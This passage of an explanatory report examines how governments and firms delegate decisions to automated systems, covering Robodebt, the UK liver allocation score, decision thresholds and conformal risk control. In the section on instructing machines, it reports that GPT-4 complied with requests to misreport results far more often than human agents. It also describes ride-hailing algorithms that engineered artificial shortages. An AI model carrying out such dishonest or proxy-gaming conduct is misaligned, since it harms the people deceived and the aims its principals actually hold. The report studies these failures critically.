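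The first two questions also count against delegating the fraud checks. A GPS trace may show a detour without showing the closed road that explains it, and deciding whether a driver meant to complete a trip requires a judgement about intention.

Uber has appealed the fine, and the EDPB notice of 8 October 2026 recorded no final court decision, so the amount could well change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a maximum of 4%. The same article cites an analysis that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled by courts or were still being challenged by companies.

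Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. An organisation could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Member states resisted part of this, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise that seemed to drop the restructuring (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). According to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the May 2026 draft did rewrite the article, but kept the "right not to be subject" and moved the point about contracts to an explanatory passage. He thinks this wastes the proposal's most useful clarification. Member states agreed their position in October, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own (White, *EU member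 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the original article still applied.

Britain has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can base automated decisions on its legitimate interests, which the EU does not allow. The company must tell people about the decisions and let them contest the outcome and obtain a human review, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The law firm thinks Uber's process might still have been illegal in Britain. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without *meaningful* human involvement, so human approval without real review again does not count. The Act also keeps tighter limits on using sensitive data such as health records, so a disability benefit would be harder to automate than a heating grant.

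Britain and the EU differ mainly in when a person has to become involved. Britain generally relies on people to object after a decision, while the EU requires a specific justification for leaving humans out. The British approach suits decisions that are easy to reverse and people who are likely to complain, but it gives less protection to a claimant who assumes a decision letter must be right.

### Limits based on discretion or impact

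German law starts from the first of the five questions. Since 2017, the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion over the outcome and no room for its own judgment in applying the legal terms. Under this rule, a program could calculate a debt but could not decide whether to waive it. A separate code for social benefits lets an office automate a case unless there is a reason for an official to handle it, which is a looser test. The office must still consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss, such as the fruit picker's payslips.

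Finland added a similar limit in 2023. An authority may automate a matter only if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, and officials must write the processing rules in advance. This effectively excludes models that learn their own patterns, even accurate ones. The person affected must also be able to ask the authority for a correction free of charge, unless the decision grants their whole request.

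These limits depend on how legislators write the underlying rules. A legislature that wants more automation can remove discretion by replacing "hardship" with a sum of money. Political promises are even weaker limits than statutory wording, because a minister's description of how the government will use a power doesn't bind the next minister. New Zealand's government said that a welfare bill would use automation only where decisions "are straightforward and do not require discretion" (New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026)). Opponents read the same bill as allowing it for "any and all decisions on benefits" (Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026)).

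Canada sorts decisions by their likely harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places a system at one of four levels, from Level I for brief, reversible effects to Level IV for permanent, irreversible ones. A system can decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

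Enough safeguards can also lower a system's score on the questionnaire. This encourages departments to add protections, but a system near the boundary could drop from Level III to Level II and no longer need a person to decide. Departments score their own systems, so they have an incentive to be lenient.

The German and Canadian approaches have different weaknesses. A decision that requires no discretion can still take away someone's entire income, and a low-impact decision may still depend on values that a program handles badly. A cautious office could apply both limits and delegate only low-impact decisions that require no discretion.

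### Australia's disability scheme

In 2026, Australia's government moved away from reserving discretionary decisions for people. Its bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". These include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. German law generally reserves discretion and evaluative judgement for people.

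The reference to a state of mind addresses a legal problem. Many Australian statutes tell an official to act when "satisfied" of something. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the taxpayer could not rely on it. If a law treated the computer's output as a decision, people would have something definite to rely on or challenge.

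But it would not make the output a good judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would automate evaluations people ordinarily make, with weak safeguards, and that automated decisions would be harder to review. An NDIS assessment may have to determine what support is reasonable for someone whose condition changes from week to week. Such an assessment does badly on at least the first two of the five questions, and a person who goes without support for months cannot get that time back.

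*Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill in August 2026 amid denials about automation. The definition above comes from the bill's explanatory memorandum, and Parliament may have amended the clause before the final vote. Cost was a large part of the debate. According to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026), the May budget had forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years, and the bill largely kept the budget's cuts.

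Other Australian politicians were trying to limit automation instead. The Senate passed a separate bill to restore human overrides in aged care, though the lower house had not yet approved it when iTnews reported on the plans. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September that would generally stop federal agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government was also drafting its own framework for automated decisions, so the country's general rules could be stricter than those of its disability scheme.

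### The dispute over automated public power

All these laws assume that a legislature may let a machine exercise public power. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr defended that assumption for the United States in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). American courts worry most about delegation to private parties, who may use public power for their own benefit. Coglianese and Lehr argue that this worry does not apply when officials choose the algorithm's objective. Because that objective must be a formula, it should also easily pass the intelligible principle test. On this view, an algorithm may even follow its mandate more faithfully than an official with private aims.

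They also apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about ending disability benefits. To decide what procedure a person is owed, a court weighs what that person could lose, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the cost to the government. If a program makes fewer mistakes than officials at a lower cost, two of these considerations favour it.

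The argument about delegation is legally strong, partly because courts apply the intelligible principle test so loosely. But a delegation can pass such a loose test and still be a bad idea. The claim about faithfulness is weaker, because a program is faithful only to its formula, which an official or supplier had to translate from the statute. If "recover money paid in error" becomes "maximise money recovered", a learned model may target claimants who pay without arguing, whether or not they owe anything. The error rate can also be high among seasonal workers even when the average is low.

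Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron make the opposing case in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures gave agencies power because agencies had expertise and could respond to individual circumstances. An agency that hands its decisions to a system its staff can't explain or correct gives up the qualities that justified its power. They call this a crisis of legitimacy. In one of their examples, an algorithm in Arkansas cut disabled people's hours of home care, and officials struggled to explain the results in court.

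This argument is strongest for a system that is bought from a vendor and makes complex judgements. It is much weaker for calculating an overpayment from payroll records, because that task doesn't require the expertise for which the benefit office was given its powers. The argument also allows for software that helps officials use their expertise, and Calo and Citron encourage agencies to look for such uses.

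The two sides disagree less about principle than these positions suggest. Coglianese and Lehr defend algorithms that agencies use responsibly, comparing them with officials who are often inconsistent. Calo and Citron focus on agencies that bought systems they did not understand. Both sides could accept a program whose staff can explain and correct it. How many agencies meet that condition is partly an empirical question, but well-chosen court cases cannot settle it, because people sue over failures much more often than successes.

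In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra considers a far more ambitious delegation, to an imagined AI that can form government policy better than people can. He examines five objections: that people need to take part in politics to live well, that a government needs their participation to be legitimate, that machines are not moral beings, that such a government would lack transparency, and that it would lack accountability. He concludes that none defeats the idea, provided that people choose society's direction and fundamental goals and keep mechanisms for control and backup.

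His defence is most convincing on participation. Few citizens now help decide how an agency carries out a law, and a system that freed them to argue about goals could give them more influence. The defence is less convincing on separating goals from methods because, as van 't Klooster argued about central banks, choosing how to pursue an agreed goal also means choosing who ends up worse off. Citizens might agree that the benefit office should recover overpayments and still disagree strongly about taking 50 a month from a family with no savings. Leaving such questions to the machine gives people less control than Sætra's conditions require, but if people settle them all, the machine's role becomes much closer to ordinary administration.

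Control and backup are also hard to guarantee, because a legal power to switch the system off does little good once the government has lost the staff who could do the system's work.

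## Writing the objective and the limits

After choosing which decisions to delegate, a principal has to tell the delegate what to do. It can set an objective, which is a quantity to maximize, such as the money the benefit office recovers in a year. It can also set constraints, which are conditions that must hold in every case, such as never taking more than a tenth of a household's income.

### Objectives and constraints

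An objective lets a program compare any two courses of action, so the program always produces an answer. But anything the objective leaves out does not affect the comparison. If the benefit office asks only for the most money, collecting from a family with no savings will score higher than sparing them, however little the office gains.

Constraints protect whatever they cover, but they don't help the program choose among the options they allow. For example, a program that never sends a demand satisfies every limit on demands. Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the law requires the office to recover every debt within two years and to take no more than a tenth of a household's income. A household that earns 1,000 a month and owes 5,000 can repay only 2,400 in that time, so someone has to decide which rule takes priority.

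Some constraints are impossible to guarantee. The only sure way to avoid demanding money from someone who owes nothing is to send no demands. The office therefore has to accept some rate of error, and choosing that rate is part of setting its thresholds.

Most mandates therefore combine the two, and ask for the most money within certain limits. The office could instead put a price on the harm:

score = money recovered − k × wrong demands

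If k is 200, a demand with a 30% chance of being wrong carries an expected penalty of 60, and the program will send it whenever the expected recovery is higher. The weight λ in the Bank of England's loss function is a penalty of this kind. Penalties suit harms that a refund can mostly repair, but they are a poor way to prevent evictions, because a large enough debt would always justify one.

### When a stand-in replaces the aim

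Principals often cannot measure what they want, so they choose something measurable that usually correlates with it. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that such statistical relationships tend to break down once authorities use them for control. This happened with the money supply targets of the 1980s.

The benefit office uses money recovered as a stand-in for money correctly recovered. Two invented claimants each face a possible demand for 500. The figures assume that people are equally likely to pay whether or not they owe anything.

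| | Claimant A | Claimant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of owing the money | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of paying if asked | 30% | 80% |
| Expected money recovered | 150 | 400 |
| Expected money recovered that was really owed | 135 | 80 |

A program that maximises recoveries would pursue B first, although B probably owes nothing. Counting only money that was really owed would reverse the order, but the office would then have to find out which debts were real, and that costs more than counting payments.

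Optimising also makes ordinary measurement errors worse. Suppose overpayments average 200, and the program's estimates are wrong by random amounts that vary as widely as the overpayments do. If both follow a bell curve, the true overpayment on claims estimated at 1,000 averages 600. The estimates can be right on average across all claims and still be much too high for the claims the program selects, because it selects the highest estimates.

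A program can also raise the measured quantity by changing the world in ways nobody wanted. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of profit-maximising ride-hailing algorithms that prompted drivers to relocate so that an artificial shortage would push up fares.

### The liver-allocation score

The UK's system for allocating donated livers has a carefully designed objective, but its effect has been contested. Before 2018, the health service offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that a national scheme then began offering most livers directly to named patients according to how much each would benefit.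 The team built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated allocation by each model alone and by the two combined, using patients whose data had not been used to build the models.

NHSBT, the health service body responsible for organ transplants, uses the combined version. A patient's Transplant Benefit Score is the time they are expected to live over the next five years with a particular donor's liver, minus the time they are expected to live over the same period on the waiting list. The score doesn't count any time after those five years.

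Two invented patients show why that matters.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy with a transplant | 32 years | 14 years |
| Life expectancy without one | 5 years | 3 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 27 years | 11 years |
| Expected life within five years, with a transplant | 4.6 years | 4.5 years |
| Expected life within five years, without one | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
| Gain within five years | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |

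The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain far more life from it. With a five-year limit, most patients' prospects after a transplant look nearly the same, so the ranking depends mainly on how soon each would die without one. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues made this criticism in 2024, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

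Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that the score did redirect livers from younger to older patients, but also that death rates evened out across age groups and fewer patients died in the short term while waiting.

How well the score works therefore depends on its purpose. If it is meant to prevent deaths on the waiting list, a five-year horizon is reasonable and the results are encouraging. But the horizon leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain, which matters if the aim is to gain the most years of life. With a longer horizon, older patients would lose priority, and forecasts of survival over 20 years would have to rely on people who had transplants decades ago, when treatment was different. More data would improve those forecasts, but NHSBT would still have to decide how to weigh a young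 patient's later decades against an older patient's next two years.

Revisions so far have mostly dealt with other matters. NHSBT updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, after examining how a different baseline year would change the scores of patients then on the list. New estimates can correct outdated survival rates, but they cannot extend the score beyond five years of survival. The changes listed in NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) concerned the maximum number of livers accepted at any time and the criteria for splitting a liver between patients.

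### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong in a simpler way, because its rule misstated the law. The program took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to explain the difference and demanded repayment from anyone who could not disprove it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved.

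Suppose someone, like the fruit picker, works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight (A$26,000 in total), and claims benefit for the other half. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. These benefit rules are invented and simpler than Australia's.

| For each fortnight on benefit | True figures | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
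| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a false debt of A$5,850. It also understates the person's income in the months they worked, but this doesn't offset the error, because they claimed nothing then.

Such cases were common. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student benefit. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the public inquiry into the scheme, wrote in Austaxpolicy that only about 5% of people with earnings on the main unemployment benefit, and under 3% of those on youth payments, had a stable income through the year. Averaging therefore gave the wrong income for almost everyone with earnings, though the error did not always produce a debt.

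That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded in 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. The social services department had advised before the scheme began that using averages this way was unlawful, but the proposal ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the advice nor the averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

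The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Shorten, the minister who later oversaw government services, gave a higher count of about 526,000 people for roughly the same sum. The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. In 2020 it also agreed to settle a class action by paying another A$112 million, including legal costs, and the court approved the settlement in 2021.

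That settlement came before the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it, which it did on 23 June 2026. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the scheme, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS, will share the compensation, which averages A$3,800 each. The lawyers did not expect the individually assessed payments to start until mid-2028, almost nine years after the government stopped relying on income averages alone.

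The program did its arithmetic correctly. A tester comparing it with its specification could have passed it, because the mistake was that the specification did not match the Act. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended publishing business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

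### Turning law into code

The programming language Catala, which Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in *Catala* (2021), makes it easier to compare code with the law it implements. A lawyer and a programmer go through a statute together and put the code for each provision beneath its text. Had Robodebt been written this way, the provision on a claimant's income in a fortnight would have appeared above an instruction to divide annual income by 26, and even a lawyer who could not program might have noticed the mismatch.

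Statutes usually give a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere, sometimes many pages later. In most programming languages, programmers tend to merge the rule and its exceptions into one long chain of conditions, which is hard to compare with the statute. The programming language Catala keeps the exceptions separate, and each one overrides the general rule when its condition holds. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports an error instead of picking one. When researchers wrote the rules for France's family benefits in Catala, they found a mistake in the official implementation.

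Such a comparison is harder when the code is old, as it is for French income tax. The tax authority calculates the tax with a program in its own language, M, which dates from 1990 and has needed many workarounds as the law has changed. Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Protzenko rebuilt the software that turns M into a working program, and checked the result against the authority's private tests. Those tests are good evidence that the new system gives the expected answers. But somebody still has to compare the calculation with the statute, because if the authority had misread a provision when it wrote both the code and the tests, the new system would repeat the misreading and pass.

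Catala can't settle what a vague term such as "reasonable" means, and the lawyer may choose the wrong reading. It would also have helped little against the concealment in Robodebt, where the department already had advice that the method was unlawful. A side-by-side text is most useful for catching honest mistakes, or when outsiders can read it too.

### When software design makes policy

Software can also change how a law works without misstating any of it. At the US Social Security Administration, officials who make the first decision on a disability claim must use a program called eCAT. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how eCAT takes them through the five steps in the regulations, with set screens and required fields, and then produces the official explanation of the decision. Judges who later review the claim rely on that explanation.

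In one update, the agency changed eCAT so that officials could no longer inadvertently use rule 204.00 to decide a claim, but it did not amend the regulation. The rule belongs to a set of guidelines that combine a person's capacity for work with factors such as age and education. Talbert argues that such a change can work as a new rule, which in the US normally requires public notice and comment. A reviewing judge would also see only that the official had not relied on rule 204.00, and would not learn that the program had blocked it.

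The agency could answer that it was preventing a known mistake, as the word "inadvertently" suggests. If officials should never have decided claims under that rule, blocking its use enforces existing law. Talbert doesn't report how many claims the change affected, so its importance is hard to judge.

Talbert's stronger example is a program that Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to recommend whether to detain or release people. The agency then removed "release" from the possible recommendations, although the law still allowed release. Talbert cites an estimate that this halved releases.

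Under his test, agencies would consult the public about mandatory systems that affect people's benefits, liberty or other legal interests, limit the lawful ways of reasoning about a case, and shape the record a court will see. He does not want them to consult about every change to a screen, and the test exempts threshold adjustments that do not materially affect outcomes. That exemption seems sensible, but an agency would have to measure an adjustment's effect before relying on it.

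Australia's aged care system has a similar problem. Assessors enter details of an older person's mobility, memory and daily life, and a program assigns one of eight funding levels, which assessors can override only in a few set circumstances. Davy reports in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that the government had not released the program's technical specifications. About 800 people had asked for a review by late March 2026. The minister defended the reforms by saying that the previous system had misallocated A$4 billion. That may justify replacing the old method, but it doesn't justify keeping the new one secret, because the program's weights now determine much of what published funding rules used to determine.

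### Instructing a machine by rules, examples or goals

How people give instructions can also affect how honest they are. Köbis and colleagues tested this by showing participants ten die rolls in private. Participants earned 1 US cent for each roll reported as a one, up to 6 cents for a six, so they could make more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways.

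| Method | What participants did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose training data that was honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goals | Set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did so, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

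The researchers attribute the results to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has plainly ordered a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. This does not fully explain the fall to 75% with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. The dial's design may also account for part of the drop in the last group, since one setting was for complete accuracy and six gave some weight to profit. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the average numbers reported instead of classing people as honest or dishonest. The stakes were at most 60 cents, so the percentages could be quite different for a tax return or a government budget.

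In further studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a person and some for a language model. In the die task, they requested cheating about equally often from both. But when the instructions asked for full cheating, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a second task, which involved reporting earnings subject to a 35% tax paid to the Red Cross, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%. The human agents refused more often even though they could earn a bonus by complying.

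The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best when placed at the end of the user's own instructions. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. That would not change the results for the dial, because those studies measured what people asked for.

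In the benefit office, an instruction to increase recoveries would let a minister gain from wrongful demands without ordering any, and a program would be less likely than an official to object. A constraint such as "send no demand without payroll records for every fortnight in question" is harder to evade than an instruction to treat claimants fairly. It is also specific enough for lawyers to check against the Act, if they are shown it.

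## Setting the thresholds

Even with payroll records for every fortnight, the benefit office cannot be certain about every claim its program flags, because an employer may have entered a payment twice or under the wrong person's number. The office therefore has to decide how likely an overpayment must be before the program sends a demand for repayment.

### The cost of each mistake

A false positive here is a demand to someone who owes nothing, and a false negative is an overpayment that the program leaves alone. Let C_FP and C_FN be the costs of these two mistakes, and let p be the probability that the claimant owes money. A demand is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The program should send the demand if that costs no more than doing nothing:

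(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose the head of the office assigns a loss of 1 to a missed overpayment and 4 to a wrong demand. The threshold is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If a claim has a 70% chance of being an overpayment, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for sending a demand and 0.7 for doing nothing, so the program should leave the claim alone even though the claimant probably owes the money.

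Charles Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* set out this reasoning for machine learning and warned about sets of costs that make no economic sense. The benefit office could produce one by counting a recovered overpayment as a gain of 1 and a missed one as a loss of 1. That counts the same money twice and lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.67.

Multiplying both costs by the same number does not change the best decision, as teaching slides from LMU Munich show, so the office doesn't have to express them in money. But it has to avoid confusing the ratio of the costs with the threshold. In an example from the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, a lender loses 1 by rejecting a good borrower and 5 by accepting a bad one. A comment in the code gives the threshold as 1/5, which is the ratio. The formula gives 1/6, so the lender should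 reject anyone with at least a 17% chance of being a bad borrower.

### Who chooses the costs

People have to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, because that is a value judgement. Records can show how many households fall behind on rent after a wrong demand, but not how much that harm should count against lost public money.

Legal systems have made similar choices. The English judge William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this implies a threshold for conviction of 10/11, or about a 91% probability of guilt. Civil courts in England decide most disputes on the balance of probabilities, which treats a mistake against either side as equally bad and puts the threshold at 50%.

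Every threshold implies a number for how bad a wrong demand is, though some people will object to setting one. An office that picks 0.95 because it sounds safe is treating a wrong demand as 19 times as bad as a missed overpayment, whether or not anyone intended that ratio.

The ratio can also differ between claims. If the office weighted a wrong demand at 9 for households with no savings, their threshold would be 0.9. This seems fairer, but it gives the office more judgements to defend and more data to get wrong.

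### When a score is a probability

The formula needs a probability, and a program's score may not be one. A program is calibrated if its scores match the actual rate of overpayments, so that 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are overpayments. The office can test this by taking claims it has fully investigated, grouping them by score, and counting the overpayments in each group. If only 300 out of 500 claims with a score of about 0.8 turn out to be overpayments, the true probability is 0.6. Sending a demand on one of those claims has an expected cost of 1.6, compared with 0.6 for leaving it alone.

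A calibrated model can still be useless. A program that gave every claim in the benefit office a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the claims are overpayments, but it could not tell one claim from another. A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one group. Among claims scored 0.8, overpayments might make up 85% of those from people with steady jobs but only 40% of those from seasonal workers.

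Developers often cause miscalibration. Because overpayments are rare, they may train the model on equal numbers of overpaid and correct claims, and its scores are then accurate only if half of all claims are overpaid. In that case, a score of 0.8 would mean odds of 4 to 1 that a claim was overpaid. But the office has one overpayment for every 49 correct claims, so the true odds are 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%. An office that didn't make this correction would send demands to people who very probably owed nothing.

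Similarly, in the scikit-learn example, developers can calculate the threshold directly from the costs if the model is calibrated and the data are plentiful and representative. Otherwise, they can try several thresholds on past cases and choose the one with the lowest total cost.

### How the base rate changes the result

Suppose the benefit office tries two thresholds on its 100,000 claims, 2,000 of which are overpayments. The low threshold catches 90% of the overpayments and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims. The high threshold catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.5%. If the program sends a demand for every flagged claim, the results are as follows.

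| | No demands | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right demands | 0 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Wrong demands | 0 | 490 | 4,900 |
| Missed overpayments | 2,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Total cost | 2,000 | 2,760 | 19,800 |

Sending demands automatically costs more than doing nothing at either threshold, so the program should not send them by itself. At the low threshold, it wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and because there are 49 correct claims for every overpayment, only 27% of its flags are right. At the high threshold, 71% are right, which is still below the 80% that the formula requires.

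The same program could be worth using in an office where overpayments are more common. With the same error rates, using the high threshold would be better than doing nothing if overpayments made up more than about 3.2% of claims, and so would using the low threshold if they made up more than about 18%. A supplier's good results in an office with many overpayments are therefore weak evidence that the program will help in an office with few.

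Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the base rate and the seriousness of the two kinds of error affect the best choice only through a single ratio. In the benefit office, overpayments carry a weight of 2% × 1 and correct claims a weight of 98% × 4, 196 times as much. Wrongly flagging another 0.1% of the correct claims is therefore as bad as missing another 19.6% of the overpayments.

The result also depends on a value judgement about how bad a wrong demand is. If a wrong demand counted as 2 instead of 4, the high threshold would give a total loss of 1,780, which is lower than the loss from doing nothing. Two managers who agree on every fact about the program could therefore disagree about whether to switch it on.

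A stricter threshold could pass the test even if the costs stay the same. If the model is calibrated, the high threshold must be below 0.8, since fewer than 80% of its flags are right. Suppose that a threshold of exactly 0.8 catches 30% of the overpayments and wrongly flags 0.1% of the correct claims. The program would then send 600 right demands and 98 wrong ones, and the total cost would be 1,792, only 208 less than the cost of doing nothing. The office might reasonably decide that such a small gain isn't worth the risk of a software fault.

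### Referring uncertain claims to officials

The office would do much better if officials reviewed the flags before demands were sent. Suppose each review costs 0.1, so that reviewing all 6,700 claims flagged at the low threshold costs 670. If the officials made no mistakes, the only other cost would come from the 200 overpayments the program missed, for a total of 870. If they approved every flag, the total would be 20,470, which is worse than sending the demands without review.

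Real officials fall somewhere between these extremes, and the case for the low threshold depends heavily on how well they check. If they confirm every real overpayment and reject every wrong flag, the low threshold costs slightly less than the high one. If they still confirm every real overpayment but approve even 1% of the wrong flags, the high threshold becomes the better choice. Once they approve about 6% of the wrong flags, the low threshold costs more than doing nothing, whereas the high threshold reaches that point only when they approve about half.

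The office can also send officials only the claims for which the program's answer is uncertain. C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. The machine makes no decision when the expected loss from its best guess is greater than the loss from not deciding. If officials never made mistakes, the benefit office would compare three expected losses.

| Action | Expected cost |
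|---|---|
| Leave the claim alone | p |
| Send a demand | 4 × (1 − p) |
| Refer the claim to an official | 0.1 |

The program should leave a claim alone if p is below 0.1, send a demand if p is above 0.975, and refer everything in between. This referral band is wide because a review costs little compared with either mistake.

The band narrows if officials make mistakes. If they approve a tenth of the wrong demands, a referral costs 0.1 + 0.4 × (1 − p), and the band runs from about 0.36 to 0.97. If they approve seven-eighths, the band disappears and the single threshold of 0.8 is best again. When officials don't have time for the whole band, they should start with the cases where p is nearest 0.8, because the expected cost of the program's best choice is highest there.

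### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

In the Australian state of Queensland, people reject most of the traffic-camera photos that an image-recognition program flags. The cameras catch drivers who hold phones or don't wear seatbelts. The company Acusensus developed them, and the transport department first used them in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The vendor's staff check each photo the program flags. Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office then review the remaining cases and decide whether to issue a fine. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for 2024.

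| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the program | 208.4 million | – |
| Reviews by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

Roughly one assessment in 1,800 led to a fine. The program can assess the same photo more than once, to check for a phone and for a seatbelt, and the fines include some that the authorities later withdrew.

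The vendor's staff rejected about 95% of the flags. If the program had issued fines by itself at the same threshold, it could have issued up to 2.7 million. Some of the rejected photos may have shown real offences too unclearly to prove, so fewer than 95% of the flags may have been wrong. The auditor presents the large number of reviews as a safeguard that lets people check more of the program's assessments while its accuracy improves.

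A low threshold makes sense when the first review takes little effort and more reviews follow, but it still harms drivers who have done nothing wrong. Each flag means that someone at a private company looks at a photo of the inside of a car. The system reduces this harm by automatically cropping the images. The transport department had assessed the privacy risks, but not the full range of ethical risks that a state policy of September 2024 required it to assess.

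The number of fines also cannot show how many offences the program missed (false negatives), because nobody at the vendor routinely reviews the 205.7 million assessments it filters out. The department does audit the program's results against human assessments every week, and such audits can detect missed offences if they include photos the program did not flag.

### Choosing a tolerated error rate

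A principal may find it easier to say how many mistakes it will tolerate than to put a number on the harm from each one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2022) introduced a method for this. People choose the tolerated error rate, and the system uses past cases to find a threshold that keeps errors within that rate. The system's scores don't have to be calibrated.

Suppose the benefit office wants to miss no more than 10% of overpayments. It takes 200 claims that officials have confirmed as overpayments and the developers did not use in training. The system starts with a threshold so high that it misses nearly all of these claims, then lowers the threshold until it misses few enough. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this as a search from aggressive settings to conservative ones that stops at the first acceptable value.

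In general, λ stands for the setting, with larger values being more cautious. In the office's case, a larger λ means a lower threshold and fewer missed overpayments. The system chooses the smallest λ for which:

(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of past cases, R(λ) is the average loss on those cases, B is the largest loss possible in a single case, and α is the tolerated rate. If a missed overpayment counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the condition for 200 claims becomes (misses + 1) / 201 ≤ 0.1, so the system may miss at most 19 overpayments. A simple 10% limit would allow 20. The formula allows one fewer because it adds one miss as a margin for the next, unknown case.

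Calling the chosen setting λ̂, the guarantee is:

E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α

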